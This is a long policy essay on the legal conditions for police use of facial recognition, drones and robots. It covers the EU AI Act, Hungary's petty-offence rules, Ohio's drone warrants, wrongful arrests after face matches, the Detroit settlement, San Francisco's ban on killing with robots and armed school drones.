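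An annex lists the crimes, which include murder, rape and organised or armed robbery, but not ordinary theft. The four-year threshold refers to the maximum penalty, not the sentence the suspect is likely to receive. A country could bring a listed crime above the threshold by raising its maximum sentence, but it could not add a crime to the list.

These exceptions give the detectives no power by themselves. Their country must first pass a law that permits live identification, and that law must specify which of the aims and crimes it covers. A country may also set stricter rules than the AI Act or allow no live use at all. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary between countries for this reason.

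If national law allows the search, the police must complete an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. The detectives then send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them. The judge or authority may approve the search only on "objective evidence or clear indications" that it is necessary and proportionate. The search must also be limited to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people it covers. The detectives might produce a ticket in the suspect's name and ask to use the cameras at two entrances for three hours.

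Article 5 allows the police to use the system only to confirm the identity of the "specifically targeted individual". The Future of Privacy Forum reads the European Commission's guidelines as making an exception for terrorist threats. A London-style deployment, with a watchlist averaging more than 15,000 people, would be hard to fit within the Article 5 rule. London's three use cases also leave approval to a police officer.

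A judge's approval doesn't guarantee close scrutiny, because only the police are likely to be heard at this stage and a busy judge may approve nearly every request. Countries must report how many requests the approvers decided and with what result, which would at least expose a body that never refuses. The written request is probably the stronger safeguard, because it commits the police to their reasons before anyone knows whether the search will succeed.

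Several uses fall outside Article 5. It doesn't require police to ask a judge before using biometric systems to identify a person in front of them who can't or won't give a name. It also doesn't cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, because that isn't law enforcement, although other EU rules apply.

### Urgent exceptions

The police may start scanning without approval in a "duly justified situation of urgency", such as when the robbery suspect is about to board a train. They must then request approval without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the approver refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs from the search.

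Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* gives an explanatory passage of the AI Act that limits urgency to cases where getting approval first was "effectively and objectively impossible". This is a much better test than whether officers considered the matter urgent, because an auditor could compare when police learned of the situation with when they could have reached a duty judge. However, in a country without an out-of-hours judge, getting approval first would be impossible every night, so the exception stays narrow only if police can get approval quickly at any hour.

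Deletion is a useful penalty, but it can't undo everything. The duty to delete doesn't cover material that the police obtained lawfully under other rules, such as ordinary security footage. Officers will also still know where they saw the suspect, and may already have arrested them. A country that wanted a stronger deterrent could bar prosecutors from using evidence from a rejected search.

### Searches after the event

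The rule for retrospective facial recognition is much looser. European Commission's *Article 26* sets it out in paragraph 10.

| | Live identification, Article 5 | Search after the event, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Approver | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
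| Time limit for late approval | 24 hours, in urgent cases only | 48 hours, with no need to show urgency |
| Uses that need no approval | None | The first identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence |
| If the approver refuses | Stop and delete the data and results | Stop and delete the personal data linked to the search |

The exemption for first identification may cover most ordinary searches, since police commonly use the software to identify an unknown person pictured at a crime scene. Approval would matter mainly once they have a suspect and want to trace that person through other footage. Requiring a check at that stage is sensible because following someone across a city reveals much more than their name does. But a false match in the first search can make a suspect of someone unconnected to the crime, and the AI Act relies on other safeguards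 for that search.

Lawmakers had some reason to treat live scans and later searches differently. A live scan processes everyone who passes, leaves little time to correct errors and may deter people from attending a protest, whereas a later search can start from one face and one crime. The difference shrinks when police hold hours of footage of a crowd and can search for every person in it the next morning. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, but one minor offence in the crowd might supply that link.

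The timing rules also favour later searches. According to the guidelines, police can't avoid the rule for live searches by adding a short artificial delay, but a delay counts as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. An officer who waits until a march disperses can therefore search under the looser rule for later searches.

### What applies after the 2026 amendments

Article 5's limits on live identification have applied since 2 February 2025. The amendments of July 2026 kept that date but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26(10). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), those rules now apply to remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly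 to missing technical standards.

Police have longer to comply for systems they put into service before December 2027. The rules generally apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A force that starts using software in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it needs approval under Article 26(10).

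In the meantime, police are still subject to the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, which allows them to use biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary and authorised by law. The standard is demanding as written, but it doesn't require a judge's approval or set a 48-hour deadline, so much depends on national law.

### Hungary's extension to minor offences

Hungary shows how broadly a national law can apply the looser category. Its police could already use facial recognition for petty offences punishable by detention, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters*. In March 2025 parliament extended the power to all petty offences. It also allowed police to ban assemblies that "promote" homosexuality and made attending one a petty offence. eucrim's *Hungary* puts the maximum fine at €500.

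This trigger is clearly worded and lets police search for an unknown person suspected of any offence. An outsider could easily tell whether an officer had complied, but the rule would still permit a search for a jaywalker or someone at a Pride march. A clear rule therefore still needs a judgement about which offences are serious enough to justify a search.

The procedure for petty offences is also weaker. *Legal analysis*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes two ways for police to search the national database, which contains templates made from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs. In the standard procedure, police send an image to a forensic institute, where two experts must independently agree on a match. For petty offences, police can connect to the system directly and receive the five closest matches, and an officer then decides which one may be the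 suspect.

EDRi argues that the law breaches Article 5. Police film demonstrations, can open petty offence proceedings on the spot and can query the database directly, so they could identify marchers during the march. None of Article 5's aims covers a petty offence. EDRi also argues that these offences count as criminal under European case law because they carry punitive fines. It adds that if they did not count as criminal, people suspected of minor wrongdoing would have less protection than suspected robbers.

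The argument about minor offences is convincing. The claim that the system works in real time is less certain, because EDRi inferred it from Hungarian legislation and had asked the police to confirm it. The database compares still images, and a search the next day would probably fall under Article 26(10), which doesn't apply yet. Hungary's law doesn't specify when police may send the image. A clause forbidding searches until a demonstration has ended would avoid the dispute over Article 5, but people would have nearly as much reason not to march.

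A new Hungarian government took office in May 2026. The following month, HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that police had accepted notice of that year's Budapest Pride, but that rights groups were still asking for the repeal of rules that could be used against marchers. Bayer (2026), in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, reports that parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October to reform the child protection law behind the Pride bans, and that human rights campaigners still see crucial gaps. The facial recognition power is in separate legislation on petty offences, so reforming the child protection law removes one reason to use the power but does not narrow it.

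### Ohio's drone warrants

Ohio instead requires a warrant for police drone surveillance, with listed exceptions. Governor Mike DeWine signed the law in July 2026, as Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026) reports, and it took effect on 6 October. The sponsor had presented the bill as requiring a warrant for drone surveillance "with certain exceptions", in the words of the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio House Passes Bill to Address Evolving Technology and Air Mobility Landscape* (2025).

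The enacted requirement is narrower. Under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.61* (2026), police need a warrant to send a drone into a house or other place, or to observe its interior, if an officer would have needed one to enter in person. Courts must exclude evidence gathered in breach of this rule, a consequence that many surveillance policies lack. However, the rule doesn't cover streets, parks or most of what a drone films.

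Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.62* (2026) then lists nine situations in which police need no warrant. Some are fairly specific, such as examining a road accident or surveying flood damage. Others are very broad:

- Police may fly in navigable airspace to observe "what is otherwise visible to the naked eye". The clause doesn't say from where, or whether a zoom lens counts.
- They may collect information from a public area if they reasonably suspect criminal activity there. The suspicion attaches to the area, so everyone in it can be filmed.
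- They may assess threats before a "large or populous event" where they anticipate that public safety will be "a risk factor". That could describe any protest, parade or football match.
- They may fly for research, training or testing with a school or a private partner.

In June 2026, a Senate committee added the clauses on public areas, large events and evidence at risk of destruction (Marcy, 2026, *Synopsis of Senate Committee Amendments*). The naked-eye clause goes back to *California v Ciraolo* (1986), in which the US Supreme Court allowed police in an aeroplane to look into a fenced yard without a warrant. The court hasn't decided a similar case about drones, and lower courts are split (Marcy, 2026, *Bill Analysis*). A drone can watch for longer and from much closer than an aeroplane can, so applying the 1986 rule to drones is a policy choice by Ohio's legislators.

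The exceptions may weaken the rule for homes. One lets police record evidence "at a crime scene", without limiting this to outdoor scenes, and the law makes evidence gathered under an exception admissible without a warrant. Read literally, these provisions would let police fly a drone through a house where a crime took place. The Fourth Amendment still applies, and in *Mincey v Arizona* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to create a general exception to the warrant requirement for murder scenes. Courts would therefore probably interpret the Ohio clause narrowly, but an officer with only the statute to go on could easily think the flight was legal.

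Ohio's emergency exception is looser than the EU's in another way, because police don't have to seek approval afterwards. They may fly when "exigent circumstances exist", a phrase American courts have interpreted many times, but a judge may never consider whether there was an emergency unless the case reaches court.

### Drones sent to emergency calls

An emergency call usually triggers a flight in a "drone as first responder" programme. Police and vendors justify these drones by saying they let police see a dangerous scene before officers arrive. Beryl Lipton of EFF, writing in Techdirt, replies that only a small share of flights may be to such scenes. Lipton cites an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, which found that drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

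The flights may still have been justified despite that finding. Callers can be wrong, and a dispatcher can't know that a reported gun is a toy until somebody looks. A drone may also show that no officer needs to attend, which could spare a person in distress a confrontation. But a loud music complaint doesn't need aerial video, and an emergency requirement doesn't limit drone use if every call counts as an emergency.

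A drone also films on its way to a call. Lipton notes that drones can see into back gardens and through windows, and that leaked footage from San Francisco showed police drones watching innocent people for minutes. Flock has added licence plate readers to its drones, so a flight to one address could record the cars on every street along the route.

A tighter mandate could list the types of call that justify a flight, such as a reported weapon, a serious crash or a missing child. It could forbid plate reading on the way and require the operator to keep the camera level until the drone arrives, then end the flight on seeing that the call is low risk. Dispatch records already show the type of call, so an auditor could check flights against the list without asking the operator for reasons. Police would lose some useful flights, because some dangerous calls sound harmless at first.

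### What officers did with matches in London

Most of these mandates rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Article 5 forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone if it is based "solely" on the system's output, and Article 26(10) repeats the rule. For live systems, the Commission's guidelines also require two competent people to verify a match separately before police act on it.

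In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent study of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition. They observed six trials from the control room and the street, and could assess 42 matches:

- Operators rejected 16 matches as not credible and accepted 26.
- Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22.
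- Identity checks showed that the match was wrong for 14 of the 22 and right for eight.

Human review helped somewhat by removing more than a third of the matches. But operators had approved all 14 mistaken stops, which made up nearly two-thirds of all stops. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone instead of a suggestion to check.

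The numbers are small and the software was much less accurate than current versions. Better software greatly reduces the number of people at risk of a mistaken stop, but it isn't evidence that officers have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes. When the cameras misidentified Mr Thompson in 2024, officers doubted the match but still threatened him with arrest.

### Why people tend to accept a match

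Experiments suggest that comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than it feels. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. Participants had to decide whether the person they were looking for was on the list and, if so, which face it was. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

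This is directly relevant to Hungary's petty offence procedure, which gives an ordinary police officer five similar faces and leaves out the two experts. Practice alone is unlikely to make up for their absence.

Knowing the software's answer also changes how people judge faces. In a 2020 study, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or a person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted their ratings by about a full step on the scale. Volunteers were no worse at telling faces apart, but they were more likely to call a pair a match when it was labelled as one. A second reviewer who knows that the software reported a match and a colleague agreed is therefore not giving a separate opinion.

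Rare errors are easier to miss. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found that people comparing pairs of faces missed a larger share of mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs showed different people than when half did. This happened even if they could take a second look. About one in 200 alerts seen by a London operator in 2024–25 would have been false, a far lower rate than in the experiment.

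None of these experiments reproduced a police stop, where an officer can talk to the person and ask for identification. But they suggest that a useful review rule would require trained examiners, a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer, and regular tests in which the force slips known false matches into the queue and counts how many the operators accept.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

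The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition matches. It obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. More cases have emerged since. American news organisations documented the four cases below between 2020 and 2026. In each, a person had endorsed the match before the arrest.

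| Person and place | What police had besides the match | What pointed the other way | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | A security contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft, picked his photograph from a line-up | Police had not checked where he was at the time | About 30 hours |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | The victim of a carjacking picked her photograph from a line-up | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect had not appeared to be | About 11 hours |
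| Trevis Williams, New York, April 2025 | The victim picked his photograph from a line-up | He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described | More than two days |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, July 2025, for police in Fargo, North Dakota | A detective compared her pictures with the suspect's | Bank records placed her in Tennessee, over 1,000 miles away | More than five months |

In Robert Williams's case, the sheet that accompanied the match was marked in capital letters "This document is not a positive identification." Detectives then held a line-up, which largely repeated the match, although it looked like separate evidence. Face search software picks people who resemble the suspect, and a witness who sees one of them among less similar faces is quite likely to choose that person.

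An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many led to the right person. Police can fairly say that the known mistakes are few compared with the crimes the tool has helped to solve. But the number of known mistakes is a minimum, since defendants often don't learn that police used facial recognition, and some innocent people may have accepted a plea deal.

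### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, thinks rules of this kind fail for a deeper reason. In the 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions based solely on an algorithm, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

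Green objects that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to algorithms in some cases and wrongly override them in others. The policies therefore make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. Green also objects that the policies let the vendor and the agency blame the officer who was supposed to catch the error, although that officer chose neither the software nor the number of alerts.

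Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification and evidence. For police, this would mean publishing how often trained operators catch false matches under working conditions. Few forces could meet these requirements now.

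Green's critique may be too pessimistic about facial recognition. Much of its evidence comes from tools that predict future behaviour, where an official can't check whether the prediction is right. An officer can often check a face match with a fingerprint, an alibi or an identity document, so requiring such outside evidence is more useful than telling officers to compare the same two pictures more carefully.

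### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 and change its rules. The settlement's main terms are about evidence:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result.
- They may not show a witness a line-up based only on a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- They may not arrest someone based only on a match followed by a line-up.
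- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.

The city also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The second term would have interrupted the process that led to the arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, because detectives would have had to look for evidence that didn't come from the face search, such as phone location data, a fingerprint or a link to a car at the scene. Looking for it might also have turned up evidence of innocence. An outsider can check compliance by comparing the dates of the match, the other evidence and the line-up in the case file, without judging how carefully an officer looked at a photograph.

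When a stranger commits a theft and the video is the only evidence, the rule may stop the case even if the software found the right person. "Independent and reliable" can also be interpreted loosely, and a detective under pressure might count a vague description that fits thousands of people. A list of qualifying evidence would reduce that risk, but it might leave something out. The settlement binds only one department and was written for investigations, so it doesn't cover how an officer in the street should treat a live alert.

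It is still much stronger than a ban on acting "solely" on the software's output. Such a ban would arguably have allowed Robert Williams's arrest, because a person had picked his photograph from a line-up.

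## Conditions for force by robots and armed drones

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and took cover in a college building. A 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation followed, according to a San Francisco supervisor's summary repeated in the trade magazine Government Fleet. Johnson claimed to have planted bombs and said he wanted to kill more officers. Police attached an explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set it off, killing him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) identifies the Dallas police department as the first to kill a suspect with a robot.

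The general law on deadly force applied, but no written rule covered when officers could arm a robot with a bomb, who had to approve it or what they had to record. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone. Johnson had just killed five people and was threatening more, so the decision to use the robot is fairly easy to defend. But reviewers could only judge whether the killing was reasonable, not whether it met the city's conditions for using the robot, because the city had set none.

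### San Francisco's clause on killing

San Francisco tried to write such terms in 2022, when AB 481 required its police to get approval for a policy on the robots they already owned. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), the version that finally took effect, lists 17 ground robots, five of them broken. They range from throwable cameras to a stair-climbing machine with an arm that can lift over 85 pounds.

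The policy limits the robots to training, "criminal apprehensions", "critical incidents", "exigent circumstances", warrants and checks on suspicious devices. A criminal apprehension can be any arrest, including one for shoplifting, so an auditor could object to a robot on routine patrol but to little else. That breadth matters less when a robot only carries a camera. When the police wanted the option of killing with a robot, nearly all the limits on doing so had to come from one further sentence.

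Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the policy, first proposed a sentence barring robots from any use of force against a person. The San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) crossed it out, according to the local news site Mission Local. The department's replacement, which the California Globe printed, allowed robots as a "deadly force option" if there was an "imminent" risk to the lives of the public or officers that "outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

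On 29 November the supervisors made two changes, recorded in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022). They voted nine to two to replace the phrase about outweighing. Officers would instead have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation without success, or evaluate them and "conclude that they will not be able to subdue the threat". The supervisors then voted unanimously to give three senior officers the sole power to authorise deadly force by robot.

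| Condition | Who judges it | On what information | Could a later reviewer find a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk to life is "imminent" | Not stated, but presumably officers at the scene and then the approver | What officers see and hear, the robot's video, reports from negotiators | Sometimes, for example if a recording shows that the suspect had surrendered |
| The risk "outweighs any other force option" (draft wording) | Not stated | Not stated | Almost never |
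| Officers tried alternatives and failed (amended wording) | Officers at the scene | How the suspect responded to each attempt | Yes, if officers recorded the attempts |
| Officers "conclude" that alternatives would fail (amended wording) | The same officers | Their own evaluation | Rarely, unless they plainly considered nothing else |
| The chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations authorises it | One of those three people | Whatever the officers at the scene report | Yes, from a radio or phone record |

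The clause didn't define "imminent", but California's Penal Code does. Section 835a requires a person to have the present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause death or serious injury immediately, so that the danger "must be instantly confronted and addressed". This demanding definition is hard to apply to a bomb delivered by robot. Officers need time to prepare the explosive and drive it to the suspect, and if they have that time, the danger may not need an instant response. Police could answer that a cornered gunman may open fire at any second, so the danger can stay imminent for hours. Both readings are plausible, and a reviewer would have to choose between them after someone had died.

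"Outweighs any other force option" was worse, because a risk can't be weighed against a police tactic. It could have meant that other tactics wouldn't work, that they would work less well, or that the danger was serious enough for officers to stop considering them. The amendment adopted the first meaning, but its second half let officers skip the alternatives if they concluded that these would fail. Some allowance of this kind is sensible, since officers shouldn't have to try pepper spray on a man with a rifle. But unless officers had to record their evaluation, a reviewer would have to rely mostly on their later account of what they had been thinking.

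The rule on senior approval was the easiest to enforce because it named three approvers and had no exception for urgent cases. If officers couldn't reach any of the three, they couldn't use the robot to kill. Its weakness was that all three worked for the department and none had to be at the scene. The rule also didn't specify what officers had to tell them.

### The vote and the reversal

The supervisors approved the amended policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton voted against. The Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, had written to the board that day with its concerns in *San Francisco Police Department’s Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022). City legislation needs a second vote at a later meeting. That vote is usually a formality, but this time protesters gathered outside City Hall and the board changed its mind.

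According to its minutes, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted eight to three on 6 December to add the ban to the equipment ordinance, with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani against. It then passed the whole ordinance, including the ban, by 11 votes to none. Five members had switched sides since the week before. Press reports differ because there were two votes. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), reports a unanimous ban, whereas KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill* names three supervisors who objected. The board gave final approval on 13 December by ten votes to one, with Dorsey against.

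The minutes also record a drafting mistake. The first motion on 6 December, which passed by six votes to five, deleted the previous week's amendments but added no ban. As worded, it would apparently have restored the police's original clause, which was looser than the amended one because it did not require senior approval. The members unanimously cancelled that vote and started again.

Mayor London Breed signed the ordinance on 22 December and it took effect a month later, after 11 public hearings in all, according to the San Francisco Police Department (2023). The supervisors had also sent a copy of the robot provisions back to committee to reconsider lethal force, but the ban was still in the policy on the department's website in 2026. The department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven uses of throwable robots in 2025, to find suspects during searches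 and high-risk operations. Officers used the other ground robots only in training.

### What the ban leaves open

The final wording, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option," is much easier to apply than the clause it replaced, but it still depends on what counts as deadly force. After the November vote, the San Francisco Police Department said in a statement that an explosive charge meant to incapacitate or disorient someone was an intermediate force option unless it caused serious injury or death. Under that classification, the same explosion could be allowed or banned depending on how badly it hurt the suspect, which officers can't know in advance.

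Section 835a of state law has a better definition, under which force is deadly if it creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, whatever the result. A blast beside a person would nearly always qualify. San Francisco could remove the doubt by writing that definition into its ban.

The policy also covers two robot-mounted devices that fire water from a steel tube to break open suspicious packages. Its stated purpose for such tools is to breach doors or devices, but the authorised uses include "encounters with barricaded suspects" and hostage rescue. The policy would be safer if it allowed officers to fire them only at objects.

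The ban doesn't mention less-lethal force, so it wouldn't rule out a robot with pepper spray, though this would probably need a new vote under AB 481 as a new manner of use. The city's rule for drones is stricter. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, drones can't have weapons of any kind and "shall not be a force option". An auditor could check for weapons by looking at the drone. However, according to *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026), the department's wider drone programme has outgrown its written policy.

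### What distance changes

Police usually justify deadly force by saying that an officer or somebody nearby was about to be killed or seriously injured. A robot's operator, behind a wall or in another building, can rarely claim self-defence. The operator can often still justify force as protecting hostages, passers-by or officers within range of the suspect, but someone has to identify the people in danger.

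American courts have no separate test for robots. In *Tennessee v Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to officers or others. *Graham v Connor* (1989) made reasonableness the test for all force used in an arrest. Judges consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions in situations that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving".

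A robot's operator may not be on the scene and often has more than a split second to decide, so courts have less reason to defer to the operator's judgement. In *Barnes v Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court also told judges to consider the whole encounter, not only the moment of danger. A court could therefore ask why police armed a robot during a two-hour stand-off instead of waiting longer. However, American courts generally don't require police to choose the least harmful method that would work. A city that wants officers to exhaust other methods first must require it in its own mandate.

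Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, raised these problems in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). Joh accepted that robots could make arrests safer for suspects as well as officers, since an officer who isn't in danger has less need to shoot. But Joh asked how much force, if any, the law should let robots use, and how far people should control the robots' decisions. Neither *Garner* nor *Graham* settles the question of human control, because both assume that a person decides whether to use force.

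The United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) are stricter than American law, though they aren't a binding treaty. Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people only to meet grave threats, chiefly to life, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional killing must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles were written for firearms, but a weaker standard for bombs would be odd. If everyone else is behind cover and the suspect can't leave, waiting is a less extreme means, and police would have to explain why it wasn't enough.

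Other principles require officers to give a clear warning where they safely can, and to get medical help to an injured person as soon as possible. A robot with a loudspeaker can deliver the warning without exposing anyone to danger. It can't give first aid, so a plan to use a robot should include medics.

Under European human rights law, courts examine how an operation was planned as well as the final decision to use force. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army by British soldiers in Gibraltar. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the three could set off a bomb, but found that the authorities had breached the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation. This approach suits robots well, because the important decisions may be made an hour before an operator triggers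 the weapon.

Distance can also give the operator a worse view. A robot's camera shows a narrow area, the picture may lag or cut out, and the microphone may not pick up someone saying they surrender. Officers nearby can supply some of the missing information, but the person approving force may be across the city and hear only a summary. A mandate could require a second source of information about who is in the room before anyone uses force. It could also require the robot to record what its operator sees, which would give reviewers more evidence than they have for most police shootings.

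### Force that isn't meant to kill

Removing the officer from danger makes it easier to hold back, but also easier to use force. An officer who wouldn't risk approaching a man shouting in a car park might send a drone with pepper spray. This greater readiness to use force is most likely with less-lethal weapons, because their consequences seem small and the occasions to use them are common.

Rules that ban only lethal weapons still let police arm robots and drones with less-lethal ones, and may even encourage it. In 2015 a North Dakota legislator proposed a ban on all weapons on police drones. The legislature narrowed the ban to lethal weapons after lobbying on behalf of the police, so officers could still fit drones with Tasers. Police in Oakland, California, wanted robots that could fire shotguns. They dropped the idea after public opposition and chose pepper spray instead, Fortune reports.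 Less-lethal weapons sometimes kill. In 2004 a Boston police officer killed Victoria Snelgrove, a 21-year-old student, with a projectile designed to release pepper spray.

Axon, which makes Tasers and the report-writing software Draft One, had an outside ethics board to advise on such products. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a Taser drone. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools. It paused the project within days, after public criticism, and nine board members resigned, including Barry Friedman, co-author of *Democratic Policing*.

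The board could advise Axon but couldn't stop it, and its members could do little more than resign. Their resignations may have helped to end the project, but Axon could resume it. In June 2026 EFF drew attention to remarks by Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones. Bry called it "ultimately misguided" for the company to ban customers from certain uses. He was answering a question about armed forces, so EFF's conclusion that Skydio won't restrict its customers at all goes further than his answer. But EFF is right that, in much of the United States, a supplier's sales policy may be the main thing keeping police from arming their drones.

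### Drones in schools

Another company, the Austin, Texas, startup Campus Guardian Angel, has since taken up the idea of school drones. It keeps small drones in armoured boxes inside school buildings. The drones can make piercing noises, fire pepper balls and ram a suspect at high speed. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports that eight schools in Florida and Georgia agreed to pilot the system. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, planned to install 39 drones for its 1,700 students.

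A member of staff presses an emergency button to alert the company's pilots in Austin, who use the drones' cameras and a map of the school to look for the attacker. According to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026), the company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the shooter within 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" them within 60. It says most shootings are over in 120 seconds.

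To fund the pilots, Florida approved $557,000 in 2025 and another $564,500 in its 2026–27 budget, and Georgia approved about $550,000. Schools that later pay for the system themselves would lease it for about 50 cents per square foot a year, or roughly $100,000 a year for a 200,000-square-foot building.

Pressing the button is a clear trigger for launching the drones, and a log could show who pressed it and when. But it's a poor trigger for using force, because teachers may press it on a rumour, and the first armed person a pilot sees could be a plain-clothes police officer. A mandate should set a separate condition for firing or ramming, such as the pilot having seen the person shoot or threaten someone, or someone at the scene having pointed the person out. The company's timetable is too short for a chief to approve each use of force, so the condition would have to bind the pilot directly.

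The pilots are also private employees in another state. A sheriff's rules on force wouldn't automatically cover them, so the contract with the school may have to serve as a use policy. It should specify who can order the pilots to stop and entitle local investigators to the recordings.

Nobody has tested the drones in a real attack. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant quoted by Blad, considers the approach impractical because gunmen move quickly and several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate the attacker. The drones also can't fly through a closed door. EFF adds that a gunman might shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, compares the system to fire sprinklers, which schools install alongside other precautions.

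The comparison assumes that the drones work. The company is working with the University of Florida to study how much faster drones can reach a shooter than officers can. Speed matters when police take minutes to arrive, but the study as described wouldn't show whether a drone stops an armed person or how often it hurts someone else. States could reasonably wait for evidence on both before paying for drones in more schools.

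### Bills, bans and a federal shopping list

Legislators have proposed very different restrictions, even when they use the same words.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ground-robot policy | City police | Deadly force only | In force since January 2023 |
| Recommendation to Sacramento from its police review commission | City police | Any force against a person by a robot or drone | Recommendation |
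| New York Senate Bill 6418 | Police | Weaponised robots, other robots that could injure, and surveillance by robot | Introduced in 2021 |
| New York Responsible Robotics Act | Civilians, with police and the military exempt | Robots or drones with guns, stun guns, chemical agents, lasers or explosives | Proposed |
| Massachusetts robot and drone bill | The public and police | Weaponised robots, and some police surveillance by drone | Passed by the House by June 2026 |

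The commission's wording, published by the City of Sacramento, would apply "without exception" and so would cover pepper spray, which San Francisco's ban does not. The Tenth Amendment Center (2022), which campaigns against federal power and surveillance, describes the Senate bill. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* covers the Responsible Robotics Act, which would not change what the police are allowed to do. In Massachusetts, the House vote was nearly unanimous, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. As filed, the bill also required a warrant before a police robot entered private property, except in an emergency, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

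Virginia has barred its police from using weaponised drones since 2015, and a federal statute of 2018 forbids anyone to fly a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits it. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), written for EFF, therefore goes too far in claiming that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. But the FAA doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, where the school drones operate, and the federal statute doesn't cover ground robots.

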